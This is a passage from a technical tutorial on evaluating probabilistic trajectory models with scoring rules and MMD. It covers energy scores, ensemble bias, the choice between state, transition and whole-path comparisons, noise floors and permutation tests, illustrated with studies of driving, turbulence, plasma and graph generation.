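For outcomes that are single numbers, the energy score is called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It equals the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most t", integrated over all thresholds t. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular score for real-valued variables in meteorology. For trajectories, an evaluator can average the CRPS over coordinates and time steps, but this average doesn't depend on how the positions at different times are related.

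| Rule | Penalty for outcome x | Expected excess over the true distribution | Required from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −log q(x) | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Density at the outcome |
| Kernel score | E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y) | MMD² | Samples |
| Energy score | E‖x − y‖ − ½ E‖y − y′‖ | Half the energy distance | Samples |
| CRPS | Energy score for a single number | Half the energy distance | Samples or cumulative probabilities |

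The Brier score also belongs to the kernel family. Gruber and Buettner show that a kernel equal to 1 when two outcomes are in the same category, and 0 otherwise, gives the Brier score minus 1. An evaluator who labels every route "left" or "right" and uses this kernel tests only the probabilities assigned to those two labels.

Waghmare and Ziegel also prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper rules whose expected excess stays the same when forecast and truth are swapped. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric in this way, because it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that happens, but not if the model merely gives some probability to something that never happens.

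Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but different rules can rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. For example, the earlier model that always predicts 0 and the one that always predicts +1 tie on the energy score but not on the Gaussian kernel score.

### A check against a known distribution

One of Huang's experiments lets us check the relation between energy score and energy distance numerically, because its simulator can generate any number of outcomes for each context. The context is a random point in a square. The next state falls close to one of two centres 2.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in each direction, and the context sets the probability of each centre. Huang trained a deterministic model, a single Gaussian and a mixture of two Gaussians, and gave the single Gaussian slightly more parameters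 than the mixture so that model size could not explain a difference. The oracle forecaster used the simulator's true distribution. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, with 2,000 test contexts and 128 samples per distribution.

| Model | Energy score | Gap to the oracle | Half the energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.9894 | 0.4353 | 0.4343 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.6493 | 0.0952 | 0.0957 |
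| Mixture of two | 0.5554 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 |
| Oracle | 0.5541 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree to within about 0.001. For the single Gaussian, the gap is 0.0952, almost exactly half of its energy distance of 0.1913, even though the energy score used only one outcome per context.

The mixture's energy score is only 14% lower than the single Gaussian's, although its energy distance, 0.0022, is about 87 times smaller. The scores are close because most of each one is the unavoidable 0.5541, which an evaluator with real data wouldn't know. Scores also varied between seeds by about 0.008, six times the gap between the mixture's score and the oracle's, so evaluators need to score models on the same outcomes before they can trust such small differences.

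The average negative log-likelihood ranks the models in the same order, with gaps to the oracle of 1.64 for the single Gaussian and 0.023 for the mixture. It can't score the deterministic model, which has no density. When Huang moved the centres closer together, to 0.2 apart, the two branches merged into nearly one bell curve, so the mixture lost its advantage. Its energy distance was 0.0015, compared with 0.0011 for the single Gaussian.

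### The bias from small ensembles

An evaluator estimates the expectations in a kernel score from an ensemble of N rollouts. Averaging over all N² pairs to estimate E k(y, y′) includes comparing each rollout with itself, as in the biased estimate of MMD². With a Gaussian kernel, this raises the expected score by (1 − E k(y, y′)) / N. In the ±1 example, the model with the correct odds would score −0.568 with unlimited rollouts, but it gets −0.352 with two and −0.524 with ten. The bell curve gets −0.524 with unlimited rollouts. When models have different ensemble sizes, the difference in size can therefore affect their scores more than the difference between the models.

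The bias is larger for forecasts with more spread, so using equal ensemble sizes doesn't remove it. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the candidate forecasts are normal distributions with the right mean and any standard deviation. If an evaluator calculates the energy score from all N² pairs of ensemble members, the forecast with the best expected score has a standard deviation of 0.38 for N = 2, 0.83 for N = 10 and 0.96 for N = 50, so a perfect model would lose to an overconfident one.

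As with MMD², the correction is to leave out the self-comparisons. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the corrected energy score has the same expected value for every N of at least 2, so more rollouts reduce the noise in the score without changing its average. Dividing by N² instead of N(N − 1) adds E‖y − y′‖ / (2N) to the expected score. In the paper's timing test, which used trajectories of 1,200 time steps, one corrected score took about 0.13 milliseconds with 20 rollouts and 0.8 seconds with 2,000.

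The uncorrected formula is right when the scenarios are the whole forecast. For example, if a forecaster issues exactly ten scenarios and gives each a probability of 10%, comparing each scenario with itself is part of the exact score. The correction is for ensembles that approximate a larger distribution.

### Scores without the spread term

Some evaluations leave out the comparison between rollouts altogether and average each rollout's error against the outcome. For squared error, Zhou and colleagues split the expected value into three parts:

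E‖x − y‖² = ‖m(p) − m(q)‖² + V(p) + V(q)

where m is the mean trajectory and V is the total variance, summed over all coordinates. The model's own variance V(q) counts as error, so removing it always improves the result, even if the real variance is large. With plain distance the average error is the first term of the energy score, and for bell curves with the right mean it is also lowest at zero spread.

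Zhou and colleagues tested the consequences on simulators of how a driver follows the car ahead. A trajectory is a vector of the gaps between the cars at K successive time steps. In one model, random fluctuations in acceleration have strength Q. The team generated synthetic trajectories with Q = 0.47 and tried to recover this value in 50 repetitions, each using one observed trajectory. Each evaluation used N = 500 simulated runs. The table gives the median estimates.

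| Criterion | Estimated Q (true value 0.47) |
|---|---|
| Average error of the runs | 0.000 |
| Error of the average run | 0.275 |
| Error of the closest run | 0.185 |
| Energy score | 0.382 |
| Exact likelihood, with all other parameters known | 0.468 |

Minimising the average error removed all randomness. The error of the average run doesn't depend on the spread, so minimising it gave widely scattered estimates of the spread. The energy score came closest among the criteria that use only simulated runs, but its estimate was still too low with one observed trajectory. With 2, 4, 8 and 12 observed trajectories, the median estimates were 0.453, 0.467, 0.432 and 0.453.

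The criterion based on the closest run changed from 0.129 with 20 runs to 0.238 with 2,000. Best-of-N error is known to favour forecasts that are too spread out, and the theory of Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this for a fixed K. As N grows without limit, the preferred standard deviation of a bell curve is too large by a factor of √(1 + 2/K). That is 73% too large for K = 1, but only 0.08% for K = 1,200. But with long trajectories and a realistic number of runs, their estimates were far too small. The direction of the error therefore depends on the trajectory length and the number of runs.

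They then used real recordings of 11 drivers who each followed the same automated car up to 12 times, 109 runs in all. For each run, they fitted the model to other runs by the same driver and calculated a band that should contain 90% of the held-out gaps. The band contained 0.1% of them with the average error, 1.7% with the error of the average run, 34.4% with the closest run, and 42.1% with the energy score.

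Even the best result is less than half of what it should be. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the driver model, whose random disturbances fade too quickly and whose average behavior doesn't match the drivers'. A proper score picks the true distribution only if the model can represent it. The coverage of the bands shows that both fits are poor, but the held-out energy scores (60.11 for the energy-score fit and 60.69 for the closest-run fit) don't, because the best possible score is unknown.

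The energy score was not always the best criterion. In a second driver model, which randomises the time gap that the driver aims for, the random parameter also changes the average path. When the team fitted all parameters together on synthetic data, using the error of the average run recovered that parameter with average errors of 35% and 48% in two tests, compared with 76% and 67% using the energy score. Because the energy score is strictly proper, it is guaranteed to favour the true distribution given unlimited data, but this does not guarantee the most precise estimate from a few trajectories.

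### Long records of chaotic systems

A single long record, such as decades of weather, can also supply many contexts. Pacchiardi and colleagues forecast each state from the few observations before it, score the forecast against the actual state, and add up the scores. These scores aren't independent, because successive outcomes depend on each other. Pacchiardi and colleagues prove that the model with the best observed score still approaches the model with the best expected score as the record grows, provided that the system's long-run behavior is stable and observations far apart in time become almost independent.

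In a chaotic system, the missing spread term does more harm the further ahead the model predicts. Small differences in the starting state grow until the forecast can no longer follow the path that occurred, and the conditional mean approaches the system's long-run average state. Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, proves that at long lead times a model that predicts this average with no spread has the lowest squared error. The result extends to other errors that compare one predicted state with one observed state, if only one state has the lowest average error. A strictly proper score avoids the problem because, at long lead times, the model's penalty depends only on how far its predictions are from the system's long-run distribution.

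Brolly tested this on simulated ocean turbulence. The reference simulation used a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points in each of two layers, and the coarser model used 64 by 64. A neural network, called a closure, corrected the coarse model at every step for the effects of currents too small for its grid. One version of the network was deterministic, and the other had the same structure plus a random input. Brolly divided 100 years of simulated training data into windows of various lengths. The model started each window from the true state, and the loss was the energy score at each time step, averaged over the window. For the deterministic closure, the energy score is the ordinary distance error.

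Brolly evaluated the closures on another 100 simulated years. With 20 rollouts from each starting state, the stochastic closure had clearly better energy scores than the deterministic one at every lead time from 1 to 30 days. The stochastic closure had been trained on the energy score, so a test with a different measure is stronger evidence. Brolly ran each model freely for 100 years and compared its distribution of kinetic energy across large and small currents with that of the reference. The error, an average squared difference in logarithms, was 0.229 without a closure, 0.056 with the best deterministic closure and 0.0037 with the best stochastic one. The deterministic closure had too little energy at scales below about 25 km, which made its currents too smooth. Brolly also used this error to choose the best training window for each closure, which favours both, but this is unlikely to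 explain the fifteenfold difference between them.

Models trained with the scoring rule were stable only if they were also trained on long enough stretches of the trajectory. Stochastic closures trained on windows shorter than 2 days, including the one trained on single steps, broke down before the end of the 100-year run. Deterministic closures needed windows of at least 4 days. The loss scored each moment in the window separately, so it did not directly measure whether a rollout's successive states formed a plausible trajectory.

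## Should the samples be single states, transitions or whole trajectories?

Brolly's loss compared the model with the reference one moment at a time, and an evaluator who uses MMD can easily do the same. The evaluator chooses whether a sample is a single state, a state and its successor, or a whole rollout. The same rollouts can get a perfect MMD or a poor one depending on that choice.

### A robot that passes two obstacles

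Suppose the robot passes two obstacles in a row, with −1 for the left side and +1 for the right. Real robots keep to the side they chose first, so the observed paths are (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), equally often. The model samples left or right independently at each obstacle with equal probability, so it also generates (−1, +1) and (+1, −1).

At each obstacle, half of the real routes and half of the generated ones pass on the left. The MMD at each step is therefore 0 for every kernel, and so is the MMD between the pooled states. But if each route is one point whose two coordinates are the sides it takes at successive obstacles, the MMD² is 0.187 for a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. The coin-flipping forecaster had the same value when the samples were pairs of context and outcome, because the calculation is identical.

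The whole-path comparison works because a Gaussian kernel on a path multiplies the similarities at the separate steps. If two paths are d₁ apart at the first obstacle and d₂ apart at the second,

exp(−(d₁² + d₂²) / (2σ²)) = exp(−d₁² / (2σ²)) × exp(−d₂² / (2σ²))

Two observed paths agree at both obstacles or at neither, so the product of their similarities at the two obstacles averages ½(1 + 0.135²) = 0.509. Two generated paths agree or disagree at each obstacle independently, as do an observed path and a generated one, so both averages are 0.568² = 0.322. Adding the similarities instead of multiplying them would give the same average in all three cases. Averaging MMD² over time steps is equivalent to using such an additive kernel, so it can't show whether the steps of a rollout belong together. The energy distance between whole paths, which uses the Euclidean distance in two dimensions, does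 show this and equals 0.293 here.

### Pooled states

Pooling the states from all time steps discards even more information than comparing each step separately, because it tests only occupancy, meaning how much of its time the system spends in each region. If the real robot always moves from −1 to +1 and the model always moves from +1 to −1, the Gaussian MMD² is 1.729 at each step but 0 for the pooled states.

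For chaotic systems, occupancy is often the right thing to test over long periods, since no model can follow the exact path for long. Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, follow the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in calling a system's long-run statistics its "climate" and its state at a given moment its "weather". They prove that, for a class of chaotic systems whose long-run behavior is stable under small changes to the equations, a good enough model's distribution of states stays close to the true one however far ahead it predicts.

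Their numerical example is the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions circle around two lobes and jump irregularly between them. The system doesn't meet all the conditions of the theorem. They trained a neural network on simulated trajectories, gave it 1,000 starting states on one lobe, and compared the predicted and true distributions at each later time. One of their measures was the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It rose slightly at first, then levelled off at roughly a thirtieth of the distance between the two lobes.

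They also followed 1,000 true trajectories from the other lobe. By the end of the run, these had the same distribution as the true trajectories from the first lobe, because the system had mixed them completely. Comparing states late in the run therefore can't show whether a model used its starting state, since a model that ignored it and sampled from the long-run distribution would match just as well.

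Occupancy also doesn't depend on the direction of motion. In a predator–prey cycle, predator numbers peak after prey numbers. A model that ran the cycle backwards, with predators peaking first, would visit the same states equally often, so its pooled MMD would be 0.

### Start–end pairs

A transition pairs a state with the state one interval later, so it captures the direction of travel. The distribution of transitions depends on both the drift, which is the average change from a given state, and the random disturbance around it, so a large MMD can come from an error in either.

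In the predator–prey study, Huang and colleagues calculate one MMD² for pairs of states and another for pooled single states. Each pair has four coordinates, the amounts of prey and predator at both times. The pooled states have two coordinates each and come from long rollouts with the initial period removed.

They first tried both state and transition MMD² on a system with known equations, using 100 observed transitions for training. A noise-free neural network predicted the average next state about as well as their own stochastic model, with normalised errors of 0.2607 and 0.2612. But its rollouts settled onto deterministic paths, and its state MMD² was about ten times that of the stochastic models. Another model greatly overestimated the noise, with an error two and a half times as large as the true noise covariance. Its transition MMD² was 0.00271, against 0.00068 for their own model.

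They then used simulations of turbulence in a plasma, a hot ionised gas. The prey is the energy of the turbulence, and the predator is the energy of the large-scale flows that suppress it. The table shows four of the models they fitted to only 25 transitions. Each figure is an average over five training sets, and lower is better.

| Model | Transition MMD² (× 10⁻⁵) | State MMD² | Completed rollouts, of 60 |
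|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' stochastic model | 1.93 | 0.089 | 60 |
| Noise-free neural network | 2.02 | 0.336 | 60 |
| Classical predator–prey equations with noise | 19.1 | 0.103 | 60 |
| Neural network with noise but no extra constraints | 18.4 | 0.174 | 39 |

On transitions, the noise-free network practically ties with the best model, given the standard errors of 0.94 and 0.78 on their MMD² values. On states, its MMD² is nearly four times the best model's. The classical equations have a transition MMD² more than nine times that of the noise-free network, but a state MMD² less than a third as large. These two models therefore rank in opposite orders on transitions and states, although the exact ratios are uncertain with five training sets.

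The near tie is probably due to the noise being small over a single change. The noise-free network's error in predicting the next state was only about 3% of the normal spread of states, so the random part of each change must be small. The kernel bandwidths ranged from half to twice the median distance between samples, and on that scale leaving out the noise hardly changes the similarity between any two samples. The state rollouts, however, lasted 768 intervals, long enough for small disturbances to add up.

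The last column of the table affects how to read the state MMD². Huang and colleagues stopped a rollout when its energies grew beyond a set limit, and calculated the state MMD² only from the rollouts that finished. The unconstrained network lost 21 of its 60 rollouts. Its value of 0.174 comes from the 39 that finished, so it understates how far the model's states are from the real ones.

Transitions are more practical when records are short. Huang and colleagues also used population counts, including counts of algae and the tiny animals that eat them in a laboratory tank. The records were too short to establish a long-run distribution of states, so the researchers reported only transition MMD² and the error of the average prediction. After training on 12 transitions from the tank, their model and the unconstrained network had almost the same prediction error (0.896 and 0.894), but the transition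 MMD² was 0.0188 for their model and 0.0255 for the network.

### When pairs determine the whole path

A system is Markov if the distribution of its next state depends only on its current state. If the system and the model are both Markov, and the model has the right starting distribution and the right distribution of next states from every current state, then its whole trajectories also have the right distribution. Comparing pairs of consecutive states is then enough in principle, although small errors in each step can still build up over a long rollout.

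In other systems, a model can match the distribution of every pair of successive states but not the distribution of whole paths. For example, real robots might pass three obstacles, choosing a side independently at random at each of the first two and repeating their first choice at the third. A model that chooses independently at random at all three matches both pairs of successive sides exactly, because all four combinations are equally common in each pair. Its MMD² is 0 on pairs but 0.106 on whole paths, again with σ = 1.

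A system often has this kind of memory when the recorded state leaves something out. The plasma simulation tracks density and electric potential across a two-dimensional space, and Huang and colleagues reduce these fields to two energies. Two moments with the same energies can still differ in ways that affect what happens next. Huang and colleagues assume in their model that the current energies are enough, and they say that systems with strong memory would need different state variables.

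### Whole trajectories as vectors

The most direct way to test the joint distribution over time is to write each trajectory as one long vector and apply an ordinary kernel to the vectors. *Speculative Sampling For Faster Molecular Dynamics* does this with 1,000 ten-step copper trajectories from each sampler, using a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance between samples. The MMD between the accelerated sampler and the slow model was no higher than between two sets of slow-model runs with different random seeds. The fast model on its own clearly gave a different distribution.

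Theory already guarantees this match, so the comparison mainly checks that the software does what the theory assumes. It also covers at most about 10 femtoseconds, since it spans ten steps and steps in such simulations typically last 0.5 to 1 femtosecond. Many processes of interest take more than 100 nanoseconds, or ten million times as long.

For slower behavior, the paper compares long-run averages of a few physical quantities. In simulated water that should stay at 300 K, the average temperature was 1.0 K too high with the slow model, 42.8 K too high with another fast model, and 1.1 K too high with the two combined. The ten-step trajectories test how the motions of individual atoms fit together, which an average temperature does not measure. But they would be too short to show a slow drift in temperature, so the paper needs both kinds of test.

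Treating a trajectory as a list also ignores which steps are neighbours in time. If an evaluator swaps the third and seventh steps in every trajectory, real and generated, the distances between trajectories stay the same, so the Gaussian MMD and the energy distance do too. Both measures still depend on how the steps vary together. Signature kernels do use the order of the steps.

Longer units also leave fewer samples. A log of 1,000 runs with 100 steps each contains 100,000 states but only 1,000 trajectories, although the states carry less information than 100,000 independent samples would, because successive states in a run resemble each other. An evaluator can compromise by cutting the runs into windows, which can show dependence between steps only up to the length of a window.

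### Perfect frames, impossible paths

Huang's experiment on the difference between single time steps and whole trajectories uses a synthetic benchmark. An object moves in a straight line for four frames, then turns down, continues straight, or turns up over the next ten. The models work on twelve numbers per frame instead of images. A fixed formula calculates these numbers from the object's position, with some noise added.

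Two of the models predict each future frame with a mixture of three bell curves. The first draws a component of the mixture separately for each frame, while the second draws one component and keeps it for all ten frames. Both had perfect coverage, meaning that all three branches appeared among their samples in every frame that Huang checked. Their errors in the branch probabilities were also similar, at 0.012 for the first and 0.014 for the second.

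Huang then assigned each predicted frame to its nearest branch, from the fourth future frame onward, where the branches are well separated. The model that draws afresh switched branch between neighbouring frames 64% of the time, close to the two thirds expected from independent draws among three equally likely branches. The table compares whole trajectories of 120 numbers and shows averages over five random seeds.

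| Model | Samples that switch branch | Energy distance to the true distribution | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve per frame | Not reported | 0.6697 | 2.161 |
| Mixture, component drawn afresh in each frame | 99.6% | 0.6246 | 2.139 |
| Mixture, component drawn once per trajectory | 0% | 0.0151 | 1.833 |
| True distribution | 0% | 0 | 1.823 |

The model that draws a new component at each frame learned where the branches are and how likely each is. Over whole trajectories, though, it is hardly better than a single bell curve per frame, which can't represent separate branches. Drawing the component once per trajectory reduces the energy distance by about 98%. Model size can't explain the improvement, because the model that draws once has slightly fewer parameters.

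The model that draws once also gets a better energy score, so an evaluator without a simulator could have found the same fault, provided they computed the score on whole trajectories.

The size of the gain depends on the benchmark. Once the simulator has chosen a branch, its noise is independent from frame to frame, as the model that draws once assumes. In real recordings, an object that turns a little early usually stays ahead of the average path for several frames, and this model would not capture that correlation. Huang lists the assumption among the method's limitations.

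### When the information arrives

A small difference between two distributions over whole trajectories can matter to someone who has to act partway through. Suppose our robot approaches an obstacle while a second robot comes the other way and must commit to a side when ours is halfway there. In one version of the environment, our robot drives exactly straight to the halfway point and then turns left or right with equal chance. In the other, it has by then already drifted 0.01 towards the side it will take.

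If each path is written as (halfway position, final side), the paths are (0, −1) and (0, +1) in the straight version, and (−0.01, −1) and (+0.01, +1) in the drifting version. With σ = 1, the MMD² between the two versions is about 0.00004. But if the second robot can measure the drift, it can choose the free side every time in the drifting version, while in the straight version it guesses wrong half of the time. With a drift of 0.001, the MMD² would be a hundred times smaller and the best decisions would be the same. If a world model generated the drift but real robots didn't drift, a planner using the model would rely on a warning that real robots don't give.

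If the two distributions over paths were exactly equal, an observer who sees only the path would learn the same things at the same times in both versions. The difficulty arises when the MMD is small but not zero, and it affects only planners that can respond to what they observe on the way. A plan that fixes every action at the start doesn't use information that arrives later.

Salvi, Lemercier and colleagues (2021), in *Higher Order Kernel Mean Embeddings to Capture Filtrations of Stochastic Processes*, define a version of MMD that depends on the filtration, which is the information available at each successive time. For each trajectory and each time t, they take the distribution of the whole path given everything observed up to t, and represent it by its mean embedding. As t increases, these embeddings form a sequence of predictions that starts out vague and ends with the actual trajectory.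 The second-order MMD is the MMD between the two distributions of these sequences.

In the example, the halfway prediction is always an even split between left and right in the straight version, but a certain left or a certain right in the drifting version. The squared MMD between an even split and a certain outcome is 0.432, however small the drift is. Salvi and colleagues prove that if the second-order MMD between two processes is zero, the ordinary MMD is too. They also repeat the construction to define third and higher orders.

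The second-order MMD is harder to estimate. An evaluator normally has only one continuation for each observed beginning, so Salvi and colleagues estimate each prediction by regression, using other paths that began similarly. The estimate depends on whether the regression can distinguish those beginnings. It also requires inverting, at each time step, a matrix with one row and column per trajectory, which makes it slower than an ordinary MMD.

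They tested it on a pair of processes like the two robots. One splits early into two branches only 0.000004 apart, and the other doesn't split until later. They drew 500 paths from each process and repeated this 500 times. The ordinary MMD, with a signature kernel, could not distinguish the pair from two samples of the same process, but the second-order MMD could.

Salvi and colleagues also tested the second-order MMD on pricing American options. Timing matters here because the holder can exercise the option at any time until it expires, so its value depends on what the holder knows at each moment. They used regression to predict the price of an option from 500 simulated paths of the underlying asset, for 25 different processes. The mean squared error was 0.00052 with a kernel based on the second-order MMD and 0.00090 with one based on the ordinary MMD. The standard error of the second figure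 is 0.00034, so the gap is about one standard error. In another financial task, finding the sign of a correlation in a model of volatile prices, accuracy was 93% with the second-order MMD and 91% with the ordinary one, each with a standard error of 3 points. The evidence for a practical gain is therefore much weaker than the evidence from the constructed pair.

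## How many trajectories does a reliable value need?

Two batches of routes from the same environment never match exactly, so even a perfect model usually gets a nonzero MMD. The noise floor is the value a measure gives for two finite samples from the same distribution. If a model's MMD is not clearly above this floor, an evaluator can't tell the model from a perfect one.

### The offset in the biased estimate

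Suppose m observed and n generated trajectories all come independently from the same distribution. The first sum in the biased estimate has m² terms. In m of them a trajectory meets itself, and these average E k(x, x). The other m(m − 1) terms compare two independent trajectories and average E k(x, x′). The first part of the estimate therefore has the expected value

E k(x, x′) + (1/m)( E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′) )

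The second part is the same with n in place of m. The third part contains no self-comparisons and subtracts 2 E k(x, x′), which leaves

E[MMD²(biased)] = (1/n + 1/m)( E k(x, x) − E k(x, x′) )

For the ±1 outcomes and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the second factor is 1 − 0.568 = 0.432. A perfect model then gets an average estimated MMD² of 0.086 with 10 predicted and 10 observed samples, 0.0086 with 100 of each and 0.00086 with 1,000 of each. The bell-curve model, which puts most of its predictions where no outcome falls, has a true MMD² of 0.044, about half of what a perfect model gets on average by chance with 10 samples of each.

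If the two distributions differ, the expected value of the biased estimate is the true MMD² plus one offset for each sample. The offset for the model's sample equals the bias that a small ensemble adds to its kernel score, so the estimate also slightly favours models whose trajectories vary too little, even at equal sample sizes.

### The noise that remains

The unbiased estimate averages exactly 0 for a perfect model. But with a Gaussian kernel, leaving out the self-comparisons removes only a constant, so the estimate still varies with which routes happen to be sampled. Suppose observed and generated robots are all equally likely to go left or right, but seven of ten observed robots and four of ten generated ones go left. The unbiased estimate is then 0.069, which is more than the true MMD² of the bell curve.

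The table gives exact values for a perfect model of the ±1 outcomes.

| Samples a side | Biased estimate, average | Biased estimate, standard deviation | Unbiased estimate, average | Unbiased estimate, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 0.0086 | 0.0122 | 0 | 0.0123 |
| 1,000 | 0.00086 | 0.00122 | 0 | 0.00122 |

The unbiased estimate is slightly noisier than the biased one, and at every sample size its standard deviation is larger than the offset it removes. This favours the biased version, which also has the advantage of never being negative. The choice often makes no difference to a significance test. For example, a permutation test gives the same result for both when the sample sizes are equal and the kernel is Gaussian.

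### How fast the noise falls

With a Gaussian kernel, the second factor in the offset formula is never more than 1. The biased estimate for a perfect model therefore averages at most 1/m + 1/n, which is 0.002 with 1,000 predicted and 1,000 observed trajectories, whether each trajectory has 24 numbers or 6,480.

*Signature-based validation of real-world economic scenarios* (Andrès, Boumezoued and Jourdain, 2022) gives the general result, due to Gretton and colleagues. If the two distributions are equal and N = m + n grows with the ratio of m to n fixed, then N times the unbiased estimate of MMD² converges to a fixed distribution. The noise in MMD² therefore shrinks like 1/N, and the noise in MMD like 1/√N. If the distributions differ and the kernel is characteristic, N times the estimate grows without limit, so a large enough sample will reveal any fixed difference. In that case, the error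 in the estimate of MMD² shrinks more slowly, like 1/√N.

Bischoff and colleagues note that sample estimates of the Wasserstein distance are also biased, and that their convergence slows exponentially as the dimension rises. If a distribution fills d dimensions, with d at least 3, the distance between a sample of n points and its source typically shrinks like n^(−1/d). Halving the noise floor then takes 2^d times as many samples, compared with four times as many for MMD in any dimension. For trajectories of 24 numbers, 2^d is about 17 million. Real routes form narrow bundles that don't fill all 24 dimensions, so the actual increase would be smaller.

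The rate for MMD describes only the noise in the estimate. A poorly chosen bandwidth can make the true MMD between two different distributions tiny in high dimensions, which still makes the difference hard to detect.

### Values from different sample sizes

Suppose one laboratory tests a perfect model of the ±1 outcomes with 10 samples per side, and another tests the bell curve with 1,000 per side. If both use the biased estimate, the perfect model gets 0.086 on average and the bell curve gets 0.044, so a reader who compares the two published numbers would choose the wrong model.

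Krimmel, Wiens and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Graph Generation via Autoregressive Noisy Filtration Modeling*, measured this effect on a model that generates graphs (networks of nodes and edges). Researchers in this field usually use MMD to compare summary features of generated and real graphs, and earlier studies had used as few as 40 generated graphs. Krimmel and colleagues generated 8,192 graphs from one trained model, drew random subsets of various sizes, and used the biased estimate to compare each subset with the same 256 test graphs. They repeated this 64 times for each size. The features were degree (the number of edges at each node), clustering (how often a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other), and spectrum (the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph).

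| Generated graphs | Degree | Clustering | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00086 ± 0.00056 | 0.0421 ± 0.0144 | 0.0047 ± 0.0009 |
| 64 | 0.00056 ± 0.00029 | 0.0268 ± 0.0076 | 0.0026 ± 0.0005 |
| 128 | 0.00044 ± 0.00018 | 0.0217 ± 0.0043 | 0.0016 ± 0.0003 |
| 1,024 | 0.00043 ± 0.00006 | 0.0172 ± 0.0017 | 0.0012 ± 0.0002 |

The model is the same in every row, but its spectrum value is four times as large with 32 generated graphs as with 1,024, and its degree and clustering values are at least twice as large. Even the values in the last row are probably somewhat too high, because the 256 test graphs add an offset that generating more graphs cannot remove.

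The standard deviations (after the ± signs) matter as much as the averages. On an older benchmark of planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges), Krimmel and colleagues used only 40 generated graphs so that their results would be comparable with published ones. Five of the models there have degree values between 0.0004 and 0.0007. That 0.0003 gap is about a single model's standard deviation with 64 graphs, so the order of the five could easily be chance.

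If an evaluator uses the same number of observed and generated trajectories for every model, most of the offset cancels. The unbiased estimate removes it on average even when the numbers differ, but the value from the smaller sample is still less precise.

### Measuring the floor

The most direct way to find the noise floor is to measure the distance between two samples from the environment. Bischoff and colleagues recommend comparing the distance between model and truth with this baseline, because the absolute values are hard to interpret. They tested samples of 50 to 4,000 points, using a two-dimensional mixture of bell curves as the truth and a single bell curve with the same mean and covariance as the model. MMD clearly separated the two distances by 1,000 points but not at 50, where a distance based on one-dimensional projections and a trained classifier also failed. Fewer points were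 enough in a second test, which shifted one coordinate of a ten-dimensional bell curve by one standard deviation, so the sample size needed depends on the problem.

Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) used such a baseline in *Watch your neighbors*, where they trained neural networks to imitate three chaotic systems from noisy recordings. To test a network, they took 5,000 points on the true attractor (the set of states the system settles into) and moved them forward in time with both the true equations and the network. At each moment they calculated the unbiased MMD² between the two clouds of points. For the baseline, they moved two separate samples of 5,000 points with the true equations and averaged the MMD² between them over all moments. They describe the result as the best value a model can attain.

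The model's MMD² started at about zero and rose to a plateau. Both clouds started from the same 5,000 points and had not yet had time to separate, so the low early values don't show that the network was accurate. Only the plateau is comparable with the baseline, whose two samples were independent from the start.

Averaging the baseline over time also hides its spread, which an evaluator needs to judge whether a model's value is too high. The unbiased estimate has an expected value of exactly 0 for two samples of the same attractor, so the average over many moments should be close to 0, and a model's single value will often lie above that average by chance.

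### A permutation test

Few evaluators can draw more samples from the environment at will, but a permutation test can estimate the noise floor from the trajectories they already have. If the observed and generated trajectories come from the same distribution, the labels "observed" and "generated" are arbitrary, and any other assignment of them would have been equally likely. The test goes as follows.

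1. Calculate MMD² between the m observed and n generated trajectories.
2. Put all m + n trajectories into one pool and shuffle it.
3. Label the first m "observed" and the rest "generated", and calculate MMD² again with the same kernel.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the calculation, for example 999 times.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

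If the evaluator rejects the model whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, a perfect model fails at most 5% of the time, for any kernel and sample size. The procedure takes little compute because shuffling doesn't change the similarity between any two trajectories, so the evaluator calculates all the similarities once and then only adds them up in different groups.

With only three observed and three generated routes, this test can't find a significant difference at the 5% level. Suppose all three observed robots went left and all three generated ones went right. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six routes to label "observed", and two of them separate left from right completely, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. That is the smallest p-value possible with three routes a side, while with four a side the smallest is 2/70, or 0.029.

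The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Suppose robots pass on the left or right with equal chance, but the model sends 70% of them to the right, which gives a true MMD² of 0.069. A permutation test at the 5% level has a power below 15% with 10 predicted and 10 observed trajectories, and about 80% with 100 of each. If the model sends 55% to the right, MMD² is 16 times smaller, at 0.0043, and 80% power takes about 1,600 of each. The number of trajectories needed is roughly proportional to 1/MMD². A p-value above 0.05 therefore doesn't show that a model is right, unless the test had enough power to detect the errors that matter. Power also depends on the kernel, since a bandwidth that is too large or too small makes MMD² smaller for the same error.

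### Correlated points

The formulas and the permutation test both assume independent samples, but successive states in one trajectory resemble each other. Suppose a robot patrolling a corridor is on the left (−1) or the right (+1) at each step and changes sides at 5% of the steps. An evaluator compares 1,000 steps of the real robot with 1,000 steps from a separate run of a perfect model. The biased MMD² averages 0.016, 19 times its average for independent states. Samples of only about 53 independent states each would give the same average.

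The unbiased estimate doesn't solve the problem. It excludes the comparison of each state with itself but keeps the comparison with the state one step later, which is almost always the same, so its average is 0.015 instead of 0. A permutation test on the individual states rejects a perfect model about 65% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because shuffling breaks up the long stretches on one side and the shuffled samples then vary much less than real ones.

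*A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) offers a test that leaves the states in order. When the two series have the same length, the biased estimate is the average over all pairs of time steps i and j of

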